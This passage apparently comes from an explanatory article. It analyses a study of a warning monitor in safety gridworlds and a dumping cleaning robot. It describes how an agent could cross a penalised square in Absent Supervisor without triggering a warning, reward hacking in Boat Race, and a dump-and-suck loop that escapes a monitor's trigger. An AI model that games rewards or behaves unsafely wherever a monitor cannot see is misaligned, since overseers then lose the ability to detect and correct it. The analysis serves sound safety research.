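| Absent Supervisor | 41 | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| Boat Race | 20 | 20 | −10 | 20 |
| Whisky and Gold | 44 | 44 | 44 | −4 |

Gallego writes that the method reached 41 in Absent Supervisor with both models tested, but for Claude this was only the best of the three seeds. The monitor's design may explain part of the shortfall, because it gives a warning when the hidden reward is lower than the visible one. When the supervisor is present, both rewards include the 30-point penalty for the marked square, so crossing it triggers no warning. The published ranges are consistent with a seed that still crossed the square in two supervised runs without triggering a warning.

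Gallego also argues that reflecting on reward alone makes behaviour less safe by encouraging reward hacking. In Boat Race, however, the model without warnings had a median visible score of −5, while driving laps earns 10. Like some of the untrained models on this grid, it was playing badly rather than hacking the reward. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because after every run this model's prompt included a statement that there had been no safety warnings, even if the model had done something dangerous.

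When the monitor gave false warnings on half of all safe steps, the mean hidden score across the grids fell by only 15%, although it fell by 59% in Absent Supervisor. Gallego did not test missed warnings, which are probably more harmful because they leave the model with nothing to learn from. A single bit of feedback for the whole run was enough to produce safe behaviour in the three grids for which Gallego gives results.

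For the cleaning robot, the result depends on what triggers a warning. If a person flags each dump, the model can easily write the rule "never dump". If the monitor instead uses Gallego's trigger, with the item reward visible and the clean-floor reward hidden, a suck earns 1 and a dump earns 0 under both rewards, so the robot can loop without a warning. If the net-change reward is the hidden one, a dump earns −1 under it and triggers a warning. The designer doesn't have to explain why an action is dangerous, but a person or the monitor has to detect that it is.

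### The same robot under each method

The dumping robot needs different help from the designer under each method:

| Method | What the designer supplies | When it deals with the dumping |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | A model of the room and a judgement of the policy | The model includes dumping |
| Inverse reward design | The training layouts and a set of possible rewards | The training robot couldn't dump |
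| Inference from the room | A model of what people did before | The floor starts clean and the inferred reward is large enough |
| Comparisons | A reference policy and judgements of runs | The reference policy shows something better than the loop |
| Danger signal | A monitor that recognises dangerous steps | The monitor flags dumps |

In a small world, the designer can also check a repair by solving the problem again. Suppose comparisons on the one-square world have led to a penalty of 2 per dump. The loop no longer gains points there, but with the three-piece bag each round still gains 3 − 2 = 1 point, so dumping is optimal again.
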